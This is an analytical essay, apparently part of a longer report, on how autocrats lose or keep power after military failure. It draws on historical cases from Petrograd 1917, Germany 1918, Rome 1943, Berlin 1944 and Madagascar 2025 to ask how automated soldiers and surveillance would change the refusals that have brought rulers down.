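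Culpability in this sense is broader than blundering, because a ruler counts as culpable if he was in charge when the war began, even if a neighbour attacked him without warning. Chiozza and Goemans distinguish autocrats who challenged another state from those who were targets. The challengers had about 0.15 times the usual hazard of forcible removal, while the targets had nearly three times the usual hazard, so the results do not suggest that starting a conflict is dangerous in itself. Perhaps secure rulers are more willing to start conflicts and other states prefer to target insecure ones. Either way, an analyst should not assume that a ruler is safer because another state started the war.

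Alyssa Prorok found similar evidence from civil wars in her doctoral dissertation, which covered government and rebel leaders in a random sample of those fought between 1980 and 2010. Leaders culpable for the war were more likely than others to be punished when it went badly. They were also less likely to end the war or make concessions, and more likely to end up with an extreme outcome, either clear victory or clear defeat.

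Croco and Weeks combined the two ideas in *War outcomes and leader tenure* (2016). They found that the outcome of a war affected how long culpable leaders stayed in office in democracies and in autocracies where domestic institutions left them open to removal. Among autocrats who were harder to remove, the outcome had no detectable effect, whether or not they were culpable.

### Why both findings could be right

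The two research teams grouped autocrats differently. In Debs and Goemans's scheme, a general who answers to a junta and a general who has purged all his rivals are both military dictators. Croco and Weeks would put them in different groups because fellow officers can remove only the first.

A made-up example shows how this could produce both results. Suppose insiders can remove half of all military dictators, and defeat multiplies the hazard for that half by 3.6 but doesn't change it for the other half. If both halves start with the same hazard, the average multiplier for military dictators is 2.3. If civilian dictators and monarchs contain the same mixture, their average is also 2.3, and a researcher who compares the three groups will find no difference between them. But if the ordinary risk of falling is 10 percent a year, defeat raises a vulnerable ruler's risk to 32 percent and leaves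 a secure ruler's at 10 percent.

The Croco and Weeks categories are more useful for judging the effects of automated coercion, because whether a ruler is a general or a monarch is a poor guide to who can remove him. In 1982, other officers' ability to force Galtieri out mattered more than his being a general.

Their failure to detect an effect among secure autocrats does not show that the effect is zero, because there are few defeats among rulers whom insiders cannot easily remove. The classification of rulers can also mislead. Researchers deciding whether a dictator was secure usually know how his career ended, and a ruler who survived a disaster tends to look more secure in hindsight than he did to his own generals. Saddam Hussein is the obvious example of a personal ruler who kept power after a crushing defeat, but a few such cases are not enough to estimate a reliable percentage.

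### Losing a leader and losing a regime

Apart from the 1992 study, all of this research measures how long leaders last, and a regime can outlive its leader. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz made the difference measurable in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), which covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They distinguish three outcomes when an autocrat loses power: the regime continues under someone else from the same ruling group, elected leaders take over, or a different group seizes power and sets up a new autocracy. About half of the regime changes in their data were from one autocracy to another, which Treisman's study of democratization leaves out.

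A leader almost always loses office when his regime collapses, so the leader data set a rough upper limit on the chance that a regime ends in the year after a defeat. If an autocrat has a 22 percent chance of losing office in that year, the chance that his regime ends should be lower. Insiders may even remove him to save the regime, by blaming the war on him alone. The limit does not hold over a longer period, because a regime can survive under a new leader and collapse later. Galtieri lost office within days of the surrender in the Falklands, but military rule in Argentina lasted until the end of 1983.

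### What automation could do to the odds

If autocrats whom insiders cannot remove already tend to survive defeat, automation may help more autocrats survive it by leaving insiders unable to remove them. Generals and party chiefs can usually threaten a leader only because some armed men will follow them, or at least will not defend him. They would have nothing to threaten a ruler with if he personally controlled machine forces.

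The made-up figures above suggest how much this might matter. Of ten autocrats who lose wars, suppose six are open to removal by insiders and have a 32 percent chance of losing office within a year, while four are secure and have a 10 percent chance. On average, about 2.3 of the ten would lose office that year. If automation made three of the six secure, the number would drop to about 1.6, and if it made all six secure, to 1. That is a large proportional fall, but seven or eight of the ten would have stayed in office for the year even without automation.

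This inference is tentative for two reasons. First, the secure rulers in the historical record became secure through years of political work, including purges, family appointments and the creation of rival secret police forces. They may have survived defeat because they were good at that work, and a ruler who buys machines may not have the same skill. Second, the inference depends on who commands the machines. If a party committee has to approve any use of them, the leader remains as easy to remove as before, and the committee has a more obedient army than any earlier committee had.

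Secure rulers may also fight more wars. Weeks found that bosses and strongmen started more conflicts than civilian machines did, and a ruler who no longer fears his generals has one less reason to be careful. In the example with three newly secure rulers, about 1.6 in every ten defeated autocrats lose office. If this group lost fourteen wars instead of ten, about as many rulers would fall as before automation. A ruler who is safe from his own officers can also still be overthrown by a foreign army, and that danger grows the more often he goes to war.

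## When soldiers and officers stop obeying: Russia 1917 and Germany 1918

Two unusually well-documented cases show how a defeat turns into a collapse, which averages over many defeated rulers do not. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia abdicated in March 1917, and Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany fled to the Netherlands in November 1918. In both countries, soldiers refused to shoot and generals concluded that the ruler was not worth saving. Accounts of the two revolutions often merge these refusals, but the difference matters for automation because a general who has given up on his ruler may still command the machines that can replace soldiers.

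### Petrograd, February 1917

Russia's worst defeats came in 1915. In that year's Great Retreat, the front line moved back nearly 500 kilometres, and the army lost more than a million men killed or wounded and another million captured (Waldron 2018, *The End of Tsarism*). Nicholas then took personal command of the army against the unanimous advice of his ministers. When the war continued to go badly, people blamed him.

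The final crisis began on 20 February 1917, when rumours of rationing set off panic buying that emptied the bakeries (Orton 2021, *The February Revolution*). Dates here follow the Russian calendar of the time, which ran 13 days behind the Western one. On 23 February crowds demonstrated for bread in Petrograd, the capital. Workers went on strike, and over the next three days demonstrators stopped public transport and filled the city centre. The police and the garrison contained them at first. On Sunday 26 February troops obeyed an order to fire, and by evening they had killed or wounded hundreds of people.

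A training company of the Volynsky regiment was one of the units that fired on demonstrators. That night its men resolved not to do so again, and in the morning they shot their commander dead, according to a partisan Soviet history on the Marxists Internet Archive. By evening about 66,700 soldiers had joined the mutiny. *Revolution and Politics in Russia* puts the garrison in and around the city at 215,000 to 300,000 men, so between a fifth and a third of it had mutinied within a day. This led the city governor, A. P. Balk, to write "We have lost power" in his diary.

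From army headquarters in Mogilev, Nicholas sent General Nikolai Ivanov towards Petrograd with a small force, and further regiments were to follow from the front. Ivanov reached the outskirts but never attacked, and the generals halted the reinforcements while they looked for a political settlement. *The Abdication of Emperor Nicholas II, March 1917* (2026), a monarchist blog post, counts Ivanov among three generals who kept their oath, so disloyalty on his part does not explain the expedition's failure. A report that month in the Taranaki Daily News (1917) credits General Nikolai Ruzsky, who commanded the Northern Front, with persuading the tsar to abdicate instead of sending troops. Most of the reinforcements never received an order to fire on the capital, and nobody knows whether they would have obeyed one.

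Nicholas left headquarters by train early on 28 February but could not get through to Petrograd. On the evening of 1 March he reached Ruzsky's headquarters in Pskov instead. Mikhail Rodzianko, the chairman of the Duma, Russia's parliament, had meanwhile been pressing the chief of staff, General Mikhail Alekseev, for political change. On 2 March Alekseev telegraphed the front commanders to ask whether Nicholas should abdicate. Nicholas had their replies by half past two, according to his diary, which Russian Life's *1917 Diary* reproduces. They told him that he had to abdicate to save Russia and keep the front calm, and he consented. The next day his brother declined the throne, which ended the monarchy.

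Historians disagree about which refusal brought Nicholas down. Older accounts emphasise the crowds and the mutiny. Read (2014), in *Revolutions (Russian Empire)*, describes a newer interpretation in which the immediate cause was the telegrams from six of the seven front commanders asking the tsar to abdicate. They hoped his removal would revive the war effort. These accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Waldron writes that the mutiny convinced the high command that political change was vital, because the generals feared the mutiny would spread to the front. This gave them a reason to abandon Nicholas, and they then made sure that no other soldiers came to his rescue.

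### From Kiel to Berlin, autumn 1918

Germany spent its last reserves on failed offensives in the west in the spring of 1918. By the autumn large numbers of soldiers were avoiding the front, and there were an estimated 20,000 deserters in the Berlin area alone. The historian Wilhelm Deist called this a covert military strike. Anne Lipp objected that men usually deserted or surrendered by individual decision, whereas a strike needs leadership, coordination and recognisable aims. Stephenson (2007) reports both views in *Frontschweine and Revolution*, a study of German front-line soldiers. Evasion was only part of the army's trouble. After heavy fighting, the elite 2nd Guards Division had to shrink each regiment to two battalions of 200 men, where a peacetime regiment had three of over a thousand.

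The first organised refusal came in the German navy. While the government was negotiating for an armistice, the admirals secretly prepared one last attack on the British fleet. According to Mark Jones's *Kiel Mutiny* (1914-1918-Online, 2016), they feared that an armistice would hand their ships to Britain and that the officer corps would lose its honour if the fleet never fought. Some also thought that sacrificing the fleet might revive the public's will to continue the war. The sailors did not know the plan, but the preparations worried them, and some refused orders, left their ships or sabotaged them. The Local reports that stokers on two battleships turned off the boilers. Those crews gave in when torpedo boats aimed guns at them, but by then the commanders had concluded that the fleet could not sail, and they dropped the plan on the night of 29 October.

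The navy arrested around 1,000 sailors. On 3 November several thousand of their comrades marched on a military prison in Kiel. Soldiers and police blocked their way, and the soldiers fired, killing at least nine people. The next day thousands more sailors joined the protest, and troops sent from outside the city to restore order sided with them. Admiral Souchon, the naval commander, was unsure whether he had enough men willing to shoot, so he released the prisoners. Within days elected councils of soldiers and workers had replaced the imperial authorities in many northern cities and in the industrial Ruhr.

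Wilhelm was at army headquarters in Spa, Belgium, and planned to lead his front-line troops home to put down the revolution. General Wilhelm Groener, second in command to Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, had to find those troops. Headquarters chose three divisions to secure the Rhine bridges, which revolutionaries had seized. One division's superiors said it was in no condition to go. Another mutinied as it assembled, and its men sold or gave away their weapons. The third, the 2nd Guards, was slow to arrive, and someone reported that its men were "totally unreliable", although their own commander insisted that they were still under control. Groener's supply chief said the army had food for only eight days. By the evening of 8 November, Groener had decided that the march home was impossible.

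Berlin fell the next morning. Its garrison numbered almost 60,000, but most were convalescents or recruits with less than ten weeks' training. The commanders relied on three battalions of veteran light infantry, probably fewer than 3,000 men. When the crowds came, the veterans outside the War Ministry were ordered not to fire, and they broke their weapons so that the crowd could not take them. Others from the same battalion sent a deputation to a socialist newspaper to express support for the revolution. The other troops soon gave in too, and the whole day's fighting in the capital killed fifteen people.

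Headquarters had also summoned fifty front-line commanders to Spa to say what their men would do. Thirty-nine arrived in time. Asked whether the Kaiser could lead the troops to retake the homeland, one said yes, fifteen were doubtful and twenty-three said no. They were also asked whether their men would fight Bolshevism inside Germany. Eight ruled it out, twelve thought the men would first need a long period of rest and training, and nineteen doubted the men would fight it at all.

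Monarchists later attacked this poll, with some justification. Hindenburg had told the exhausted officers that the situation was nearly hopeless before they answered, and one of them came to believe that Groener had staged the poll. Four commanders who arrived late all told headquarters that the war could not continue but that their troops would stand behind the Kaiser. But Groener had already told Wilhelm, without waiting for the result, that the army would march home in good order under its generals, but not under him.

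The chancellor, Prince Max of Baden, then announced the abdication without Wilhelm's agreement. At four in the afternoon a staff officer reported that the storm-troop battalion guarding the Kaiser was no longer reliable, though its own officers denied this. Wilhelm left at five the next morning, escorted by seventy men from that battalion.

### Which refusals machines would have removed

The table shows the results of the link test for both collapses if soldiers and ships were automated, operators were human, and generals kept their place in the chain of command.

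| Link | Who acted or refused | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bread shortage and strikes in Petrograd | Shoppers and workers | Open |
| Garrison mutiny, 27 February 1917 | About 66,700 soldiers | Narrowed to operators |
| Halting of the relief force | A few generals | Open |
| Advice to abdicate, 2 March 1917 | Alekseev and the front commanders | Open |
| Allied advance, 1918 | Foreign armies | Open |
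| Evasion of duty at the front | Large numbers of soldiers | Narrowed to operators |
| Refusal to sail, October 1918 | Sailors and stokers | Narrowed to operators and technicians |
| Reinforcements change sides at Kiel | Soldiers | Narrowed to operators |
| Berlin garrison gives way | Soldiers | Narrowed to operators |
| Headquarters abandons the Kaiser | Groener and Hindenburg | Open |

Machines would have made the largest difference on the day after a shooting. In Petrograd, soldiers who fired on Sunday mutinied on Monday. On 3 November, soldiers in Kiel opened fire, and the reinforcements changed sides the next day. Soldiers had a night to talk about what they or others had done before the next order came. Machines would have kept firing unless their operators, who would also have had a night to think, refused.

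Automation would end a ruler's dependence on his generals only if he commanded the machines himself and had a working connection to them. Nicholas spent the decisive hours on a train and then at the headquarters of General Ruzsky, who wanted him to abdicate. He learned his commanders' views through a telegraph service that the generals controlled. If he had had obedient machines but could reach them only through Ruzsky, he would have been in much the same position.

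Machines might still have changed what the generals wanted. The Russian commanders feared that mutiny would spread to the front. With an army that could not mutiny, they would have had no such fear and might have let Ivanov go ahead. Groener had other reasons besides the unreliability of his troops. He could not pull enough divisions out of the line before an armistice, and he would have had to fight across 600 kilometres of hostile territory with little food. Machine troops could have been just as short of transport and just as necessary for fighting the Allies, so he could well have reached the same conclusion.

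Some of the pressure had nothing to do with obedience. Loyal soldiers would not have ended Petrograd's bread shortage. The Allies would have kept advancing even if German garrisons had not mutinied, and their blockade would have kept German civilians hungry. The railways were an intermediate case. As the 2nd Guards moved towards Spa, railway workers abandoned their posts, and the troops had to load and move their own trains. Automated troops would have been delayed too, unless the railway was also automated.

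When the German stokers refused to sail in 1918, they exposed the regime to revolution, but they also stopped a blunder. Automation would have removed that check, because an uncrewed fleet would have sailed on the orders of admirals who were working against their own government's attempt to end the war. It might have lost the battle and wrecked the armistice talks, leaving the regime to face a worse defeat a few weeks later.

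Several of the refusals that decided Wilhelm's fate were only reports or predictions of refusal. The thirty-nine officers did not disobey anyone, and his escort came from the same battalion whose alleged disloyalty had frightened him into leaving. A ruler with automated guards could fall for the same reason if the person monitoring the system tells him, truthfully or not, that it will no longer protect him.

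### When security forces defect today

Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?* draws on 157 uprisings between 1945 and 2013. It reports that militaries with political power of their own were far more likely to repress pro-democracy uprisings, and that their soldiers defected less often, as in China in 1989 and Bahrain in 2011. One plausible reason is that such an army has much to lose under a new government. But the pattern is an average, and it may be skewed if people take on a powerful army only in unusual circumstances. The German high command was very powerful in 1918, yet it gave up the Kaiser because by then it could protect the army better without him.

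A ruler may try to secure obedience by building forces loyal to him personally, but the political scientist McLauchlin finds that personalist regimes are especially prone to rebellions in which part of the army breaks away (discussed in Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II*). Loyalty seems to last longer when it comes from a shared history. According to *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, regimes founded in violent social revolution tend to have cohesive parties and loyal security forces, and they have often outlasted large policy failures.

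None of these findings would apply directly to machines, which have no history and no interests to protect, but they would still apply to the generals and operators who direct the machines. If generals remain in charge of an automated army, it may therefore act largely in their interests, with fewer subordinates able to object.

Madagascar is a recent example of a single unit defecting. Protests began on 25 September 2025 over power and water shortages, and President Andry Rajoelina responded by dismissing his government. On 11 October soldiers from a unit called CAPSAT joined the crowds and called on the security forces to "refuse orders to shoot". AFP reported in *Madagascar soldiers join protestors as thousands gather in Antananarivo* (2025) that police had been using tear gas and stun grenades but left when the soldiers arrived. The United Nations had by then counted at least 22 deaths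 since the protests began, a figure Rajoelina disputed.

CAPSAT, a Madagascar army unit, consisted of administrative and technical officers rather than assault troops, according to AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025). Its mutiny shows that technicians can start one. Its strength came partly from its appeals to others. Africanews' *Madagascar* (2025) quotes soldiers urging comrades to close their gates and ignore orders to shoot, and asking for planes to be kept from leaving. The same unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power sixteen years earlier.

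On 12 October CAPSAT claimed command of the whole military, and Rajoelina fled the country. Two days later parliament voted to impeach him, and a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, announced that the army had taken power, as DW (2025) reported. He dissolved every institution except the lower house.

Machine police would have ignored the soldiers' appeal, though their operators might have listened. But CAPSAT's troops also clashed with gendarmes on their way into the city, according to DW. Automating the police would not stop an armed unit from fighting the machines or seizing the building where their operators sit. To prevent that, a ruler would have to automate the army's other units, or at least make sure that none of them could beat the machines.

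### Does defection cause the collapse or follow it?

Soldiers may desert only regimes that are already finished, and some of the evidence fits this view. In April 1917, over a month after the abdication, Alekseev reported 7,688 deserters from two fronts in a single week and called the number a considerable underestimate. He added that offenders had stopped fearing punishment because they thought it so unlikely (*Breakdown of Discipline on the Front*). Groener recalled in his memoirs, excerpted in *Wilhelm Groener on the Ebert-Groener Pact* (1957), that the returning German troops stayed under their officers' control until they met the revolution at the Rhine. In Munich, a division with an excellent combat record laid down its rifles when revolutionaries who had already taken the city called out to it.

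The order of events in Petrograd is harder to explain this way. When the Volynsky company resolved to stop shooting, the government was still in office, and its troops had obeyed orders to fire earlier that day. The high command turned against Nicholas only after the mutiny had spread. In Madagascar, too, CAPSAT changed sides before the president fled and parliament removed him.

Russia's monarchy survived a wave of mutinies in the revolution of 1905. *Mutiny amid Repression* counts fifteen in late October and forty-four in the first half of November, before they reached a peak of eighty-six. The regime had some 60,000 Cossacks to use against the unrest, which was too few, but in December the garrisons in European Russia returned to obedience. The regime's survival after so many mutinies suggests that mutiny is not merely a symptom of collapse. The comparison with 1917 is imperfect because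 Russia was no longer at war by December 1905, whereas in 1917 the generals had a front to worry about.

Defection looks more like a cause of the regime's fall in Russia than in Germany. Germany had already lost the war, and on 23 October the American president, Woodrow Wilson, had strongly hinted that he wanted the monarchy gone. Obedient troops might have kept Nicholas in power for months or longer, but they probably could not have kept Wilhelm there for long. Automated coercion would therefore have mattered more in Russia than in Germany.

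Disobedience weakens a regime, and a weakening regime also prompts more disobedience, as in the cascade among ten units. To judge whether obedience could still save a ruler, an analyst should look at the earliest refusals, because the later and larger ones often come when he can no longer be saved.

### Signs to look for

- A unit that has just fired on a crowd. Its obedience that day is weak evidence about the next. Men who stay in barracks, or commanders who quietly send a different unit the following morning, are better evidence.
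- Reinforcements that arrive late or unprepared. When the 2nd Guards first sent men towards Berlin, the advance party included the veterinary section, and mutineers disarmed it at the station.
- Confused orders. Berlin's best troops received changing missions, too little ammunition and irregular meals in the days before they gave way.
- Generals who consult each other about the ruler. Once a chief of staff asks his commanders whether the ruler should stay, he has shown them that the question is open.
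- Another authority that officers can obey. A Duma committee formed on the day of the Petrograd mutiny, and it gave the generals someone to negotiate with.
- Changes in who controls the machines. If a regime has automated its forces, an analyst should find out who can halt them, and whether the ruler's orders can reach them without passing through those people. A ruler who suddenly replaces the operators, or moves the controls into his own residence, probably doubts that the current staff would obey him.

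## When the ruling elite abandons a failed leader

The Russian and German generals abandoned their rulers after soldiers had begun to disobey. Insiders can also turn on a leader whose police and army still follow orders, and since the Second World War they have removed far more dictators than crowds or foreign armies. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional procedure such as an election, and he could establish how 303 of them fell.

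| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68 |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11 |
| Stepping down under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10 |
| Assassination | 20 | 7 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5 |

"Insiders" covers the inner circle, the government and the repressive apparatus, so it includes both Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and the officers who ousted Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966. The 68 percent figure therefore mixes elite abandonment with defection by soldiers. It also counts leaders rather than regimes, and it doesn't show how many of those leaders had blundered first.

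The share has probably fallen since the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that popular protest now accounts for a larger share of departures and coups for a smaller one, partly because Western powers' aims have changed.

### Why insiders act, and why they hesitate

A failure gives insiders reasons to remove the leader. It makes them doubt his judgment, and they may expect a victorious enemy or an angry crowd to punish them along with him. If they remove him first, they can blame him for the disaster and perhaps negotiate better terms.

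To remove a leader, members of the elite need to know that enough of their colleagues agree, and they need somewhere to talk without looking like plotters. They also need some armed force to arrest the leader and hold the capital against anyone who stays loyal. Each would rather somebody else went first, like the commanders in the ten-unit example, because a minister who confides in the wrong colleague may be killed.

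Svolik argues that this hesitation can make a ruler permanently stronger. His allies can stop him from taking their power only by threatening to overthrow him. If they aren't sure a rebellion would work, they may let a small seizure of power pass, and after several of these they can no longer threaten him at all. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat, and one whose allies can still check him a contested autocrat. Established autocrats usually lose power in some way other than a rebellion by their allies. A foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

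Councils such as a politburo or a junta make this outcome less likely. When insiders meet regularly under known rules, they can see whether the ruler is following those rules, and they are less likely to start a needless confrontation over a rumour. A council also gives them a lawful reason to meet.

### Who attempts coups when a civil war goes badly

Insiders may also hold back because whoever replaces a failed leader may inherit the blame for his war. Sudduth (2020) tested this in *Who Punishes the Leader?*, using data on 311 leaders in 79 countries that had civil wars between 1989 and 2015. Sudduth uses Croco's distinction between leaders who are culpable for a war and those who are not. The data contain 40 coup attempts, 20 by members of the ruling coalition and 20 by outsiders, mostly middle- and lower-ranking officers.

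Army officers in Sierra Leone removed two leaders during the same war. President Joseph Momoh was in office when rebels invaded in 1991, and his army lacked weapons, transport and regular pay. In April 1992 Captain Valentine Strasser and other junior officers who had seen the fighting overthrew him. Strasser was not culpable for the war, which started before he took power, and he later began peace talks. In January 1996 his deputy, Brigadier General Julius Maada Bio, removed him because they disagreed about how to handle the talks and the planned election.

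Sudduth found the same pattern across the data. When a leader was culpable, an increase in government battle deaths from the 25th to the 75th percentile raised the monthly chance of an outsider coup attempt from 0.06 to 0.09 percent. When a leader was not culpable and peace talks were under way, the same increase raised the monthly chance of an insider attempt from 0.4 to 1.6 percent, which would be a rise from about 5 to about 18 percent over a full year.

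The evidence that insiders hold back from coups against a culpable leader is weaker than it first appears. Sudduth found no statistically significant link between battle deaths and insider coups against culpable leaders, but the estimated coefficient, 0.159, is not far below the 0.233 for outsider coups and is much less precise. Twenty coups of each kind are too few to rule out that insiders respond to a culpable leader's losses about as strongly as outsiders do.

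### Rome, July 1943

Italy and Germany were allies, and both were losing the war by the summer of 1943. Italian insiders removed their dictator within weeks of an invasion. German officers tried the same a year later and failed.

The Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July 1943. *The Climax*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes three groups already plotting against Benito Mussolini: dissident Fascists led by Dino Grandi and Count Ciano, the underground anti-Fascist parties, and officers at the high command. All three could reach King Victor Emmanuel III through his private secretary. The king was hard to persuade, and on 15 July he told Marshal Pietro Badoglio that planned coups rarely succeeded, especially in Italy, where people were not used to keeping secrets.

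Four days later, Mussolini met Hitler but failed to tell him that Italy had to leave the war. Allied aircraft bombed Rome the same day. The king made up his mind on 20 July. The high command moved a motorized division and an armoured division near Rome to deal with the Fascist militia, and a general planned Mussolini's arrest for shortly after his next royal audience, on 26 July.

Mussolini had meanwhile called a meeting of the Fascist Grand Council, which had not met for more than three years. Grandi proposed a motion that the king resume command of the armed forces. He and an ally had estimated that 4 of the 27 other members were for the motion, 7 against and 16 undecided. He took two hand grenades to the meeting in case he had to fight his way out. After a debate of nearly nine hours, 19 of the 28 men present voted for the motion. Mussolini went to the king the next day and argued that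 the vote did not oblige him to resign. The king told him that Badoglio was taking his place, and police officers drove him away in an ambulance.

Accounts differ on how much the vote mattered. The Carabinieri (2023), the military police force that arrested Mussolini, say the vote "effectively dismissed" him. *The Climax* calls it a sideshow that gave the king an occasion to act. The second view fits the dates better, because the king had decided to act and the troops were moving before anyone voted. But the vote showed the king that most party leaders would not defend Mussolini.

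### Berlin, July 1944

The German plotters had been trying to kill Hitler for over a year. In March 1943 Colonel Henning von Tresckow's group put a bomb on his plane, but it did not explode. Tresckow also tried to recruit field marshals. One of them, Günther von Kluge, agreed at times but hesitated at the last minute.

The plotters planned to take power using an official emergency scheme called Valkyrie, under which the army's reserve forces inside Germany would restore order after heavy bombing or a revolt by forced labourers. Only Hitler or the reserve commander, General Friedrich Fromm, could activate it. The plotters rewrote the orders so that the troops would occupy ministries and arrest Nazi leaders. The troops would believe that Hitler was dead and that party leaders were trying to seize power.

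On 20 July 1944 Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb under a table at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Someone moved it behind a table leg, and Hitler survived with minor injuries. General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the Reserve Army, refused to act once he heard that Hitler was alive. In Berlin, the plotters sent Major Otto Remer's guard battalion to seal off the government quarter, but the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, put Remer through to Hitler on the telephone. Hitler told him to crush the revolt, which was over within hours.

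Fromm had Stauffenberg shot that night, but the regime later executed Fromm for failing to act against the plot. The secret police arrested about 7,000 people in the following months, and the regime executed 4,980 of them. Germany fought on until the Allies conquered it in May 1945.

### What differed

King Victor Emmanuel of Italy could legally dismiss Mussolini, who was only his prime minister, and expect the army to accept it. No German could dismiss Hitler, who had taken over the president's powers when Hindenburg died in 1934. The German plotters therefore had to kill him, since officers would obey him as long as he lived.

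This partly determined who controlled the capital. The Italian high command could move two divisions towards Rome openly because those divisions already took its orders. The German plotters had to trick troops into obeying them, which worked only until somebody reached Hitler by telephone.

Surveillance does not reliably stop elite plots. Mussolini's secret police and the Germans repeatedly warned him of plots, but he told them they read too many crime novels. By July 1944 the German secret police were closing in on the conspirators against Hitler, but this made the conspirators act sooner rather than give up.

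Chance also played a part. If the bomb had killed Hitler, Fromm might have cooperated, and Remer could not have spoken to Hitler. The Italian plan depended less on luck, because the king could have Mussolini arrested without killing him and still expect the army to obey.

Of the two cases, only the German one fits Sudduth's pattern. Most of the active German plotters had no say in Hitler's decisions, as one would expect when the leader is culpable. Mussolini was just as culpable, yet his own insiders removed him. Perhaps they were able to because the king replaced him with Badoglio, who had resigned as chief of the general staff after the failed invasion of Greece and was less closely associated with the war.

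### What insiders could still use against a ruler with machines

The table applies the link test to both cases on the assumption that machines do the policing and fighting while people still command them.

| Link | Italy, 1943 | Germany, 1944 | Verdict with machine forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders find allies | Through the king's secretary and the Grand Council | By secret approaches over several years | Narrowed by surveillance |
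| Someone can lawfully replace the ruler | The king | Nobody | Open, unless the ruler abolishes the post |
| Plotters hold the capital | Two divisions near Rome | Deceived units, for a few hours | Narrowed to people who can command the machines |
| Plotters seize or kill the ruler | Police officers arrest him | The bomb fails | Narrowed to people who can get past his guards |
| The forces accept a successor | They do | They stay with Hitler | Narrowed to people who control the machines' authorisation |

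The last row may matter most. The Valkyrie plotters treated soldiers almost as machines, sending them orders that looked valid rather than asking them to rebel. Machines that obey any properly authorised order would have carried these out without suspicion, and would have stopped just as promptly when Hitler cancelled them. A plot against a ruler with a machine army would therefore depend on whose orders the machines accept. If they obey the head of state and he can dismiss the ruler, something like the Italian coup remains possible. If they obey the ruler personally and nobody can revoke his authority, insiders are in the same position as the German plotters or a worse one.

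In a fully automated regime, insiders lose most of their leverage over the ruler. A minister can't halt his ministry by resigning if machines run it, and a general has no troops to withdraw. They might keep physical access to the ruler, any power they have to approve or cancel his orders, and contacts with foreign governments that would recognise a successor. The engineers who maintain the system might have more of this remaining leverage than the ministers.

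The ruler would also have less reason to keep a council. Rulers tolerate politburos and juntas largely because they need the members' cooperation. Mussolini could have avoided the vote by not calling the meeting, and a ruler who needed nobody's help to govern could more easily refuse to call one.

### Conspiracy under machine surveillance

Software that tracks officials' calls, messages and movements would probably have caught a plot like Tresckow's, whose members spent well over a year approaching people who might refuse. It would be less likely to catch two officials who have good reason to meet every day and make up their minds in one conversation. In Rome, Grandi thought more than half the council was undecided a few days before the vote, and no system could have discovered intentions those men hadn't yet formed.

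Surveillance makes a plot harder to keep secret, but automation can make it easier by reducing the number of people needed. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a plot needs 20 people and each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If surveillance raises the risk to 20 percent per person, that chance drops to about 1 percent. But if the regime has also automated its forces so that three people can take control of them, a plot by those three has a 51 percent chance of staying secret at the same 20 percent risk, which is better than the original plot's chance.

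However, a ruler can watch three people much more closely than twenty, and he can choose the three for their loyalty. In this example he is better off only if the risk per person exceeds about 29 percent, which he might well achieve. But he can't easily do without the three, and each could do him more damage than any of the twenty could have.

Machine surveillance therefore seems likely to make wide conspiracies very rare but leave small ones possible. Its effect also depends on who reads the reports. A surveillance chief who learns that three generals want the ruler gone can report or join them. If the reports go straight to the ruler, he can still dismiss the reports, as Mussolini did.

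### A new ruler or a new regime

A successful plot can save the regime. After Brezhnev replaced Khrushchev, the Soviet system lasted another 27 years.

Insiders who remove a leader don't always get what they intended. Grandi and Ciano wanted to replace Mussolini and keep the Fascist system, and the king wanted only gradual change. Instead the system collapsed and Badoglio's government surrendered in September, a result that Smith's *Bombing to Surrender* credits largely to Allied air power. German paratroopers had rescued Mussolini by mid-September, and a court of his new government in the north later sentenced Ciano and four others to death for voting against him. Italians abolished the monarchy in 1946. Removing a leader probably endangers the regime most when, as in Italy, the failure that discredited him continues and his successor cannot stop it.

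A successor would have a better chance of preserving the regime if its forces were automated, because he would inherit them without losses to mutiny or desertion. He would also know how a ruler can lose control of those forces, so he would have good reason to reduce the number of people who could take control from him.

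## When the population revolts after a failure

A plot can succeed with a handful of insiders because they can reach the ruler or his forces. Ordinary people usually can't, but in large numbers they can bring down a regime by making soldiers unwilling to shoot, stopping the economy with strikes, or physically overwhelming the forces in front of them.

### How often mass campaigns succeed

In the best-known count of how often uprisings succeed, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the violent ones. They argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, so soldiers and officials are more likely to know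 somebody in the crowd. Campaigns were also much more likely to succeed when security forces defected.

Later work qualifies these results. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley pointed out in 2018 that many supposedly nonviolent uprisings included riots, stone-throwing and petrol bombs. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because people may find it easier to protest peacefully against a regime that is already weak.

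Nonviolent campaigns also became less successful before any regime had machine police. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent, and campaigns relied more on demonstrations and less on strikes. Chenoweth had earlier found that no campaign failed once 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak, but later identified exceptions, including Bahrain in 2011.

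Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* gives a more recent estimate for elected governments that are becoming authoritarian. It estimates that opponents who use only courts, legislatures and elections have about a 7.5 percent chance of stopping the slide, and that broad civil resistance raises the chance to around 53 percent. Opponents of an established dictatorship rarely have such institutions to work with, so neither figure is a good guide to their chances.

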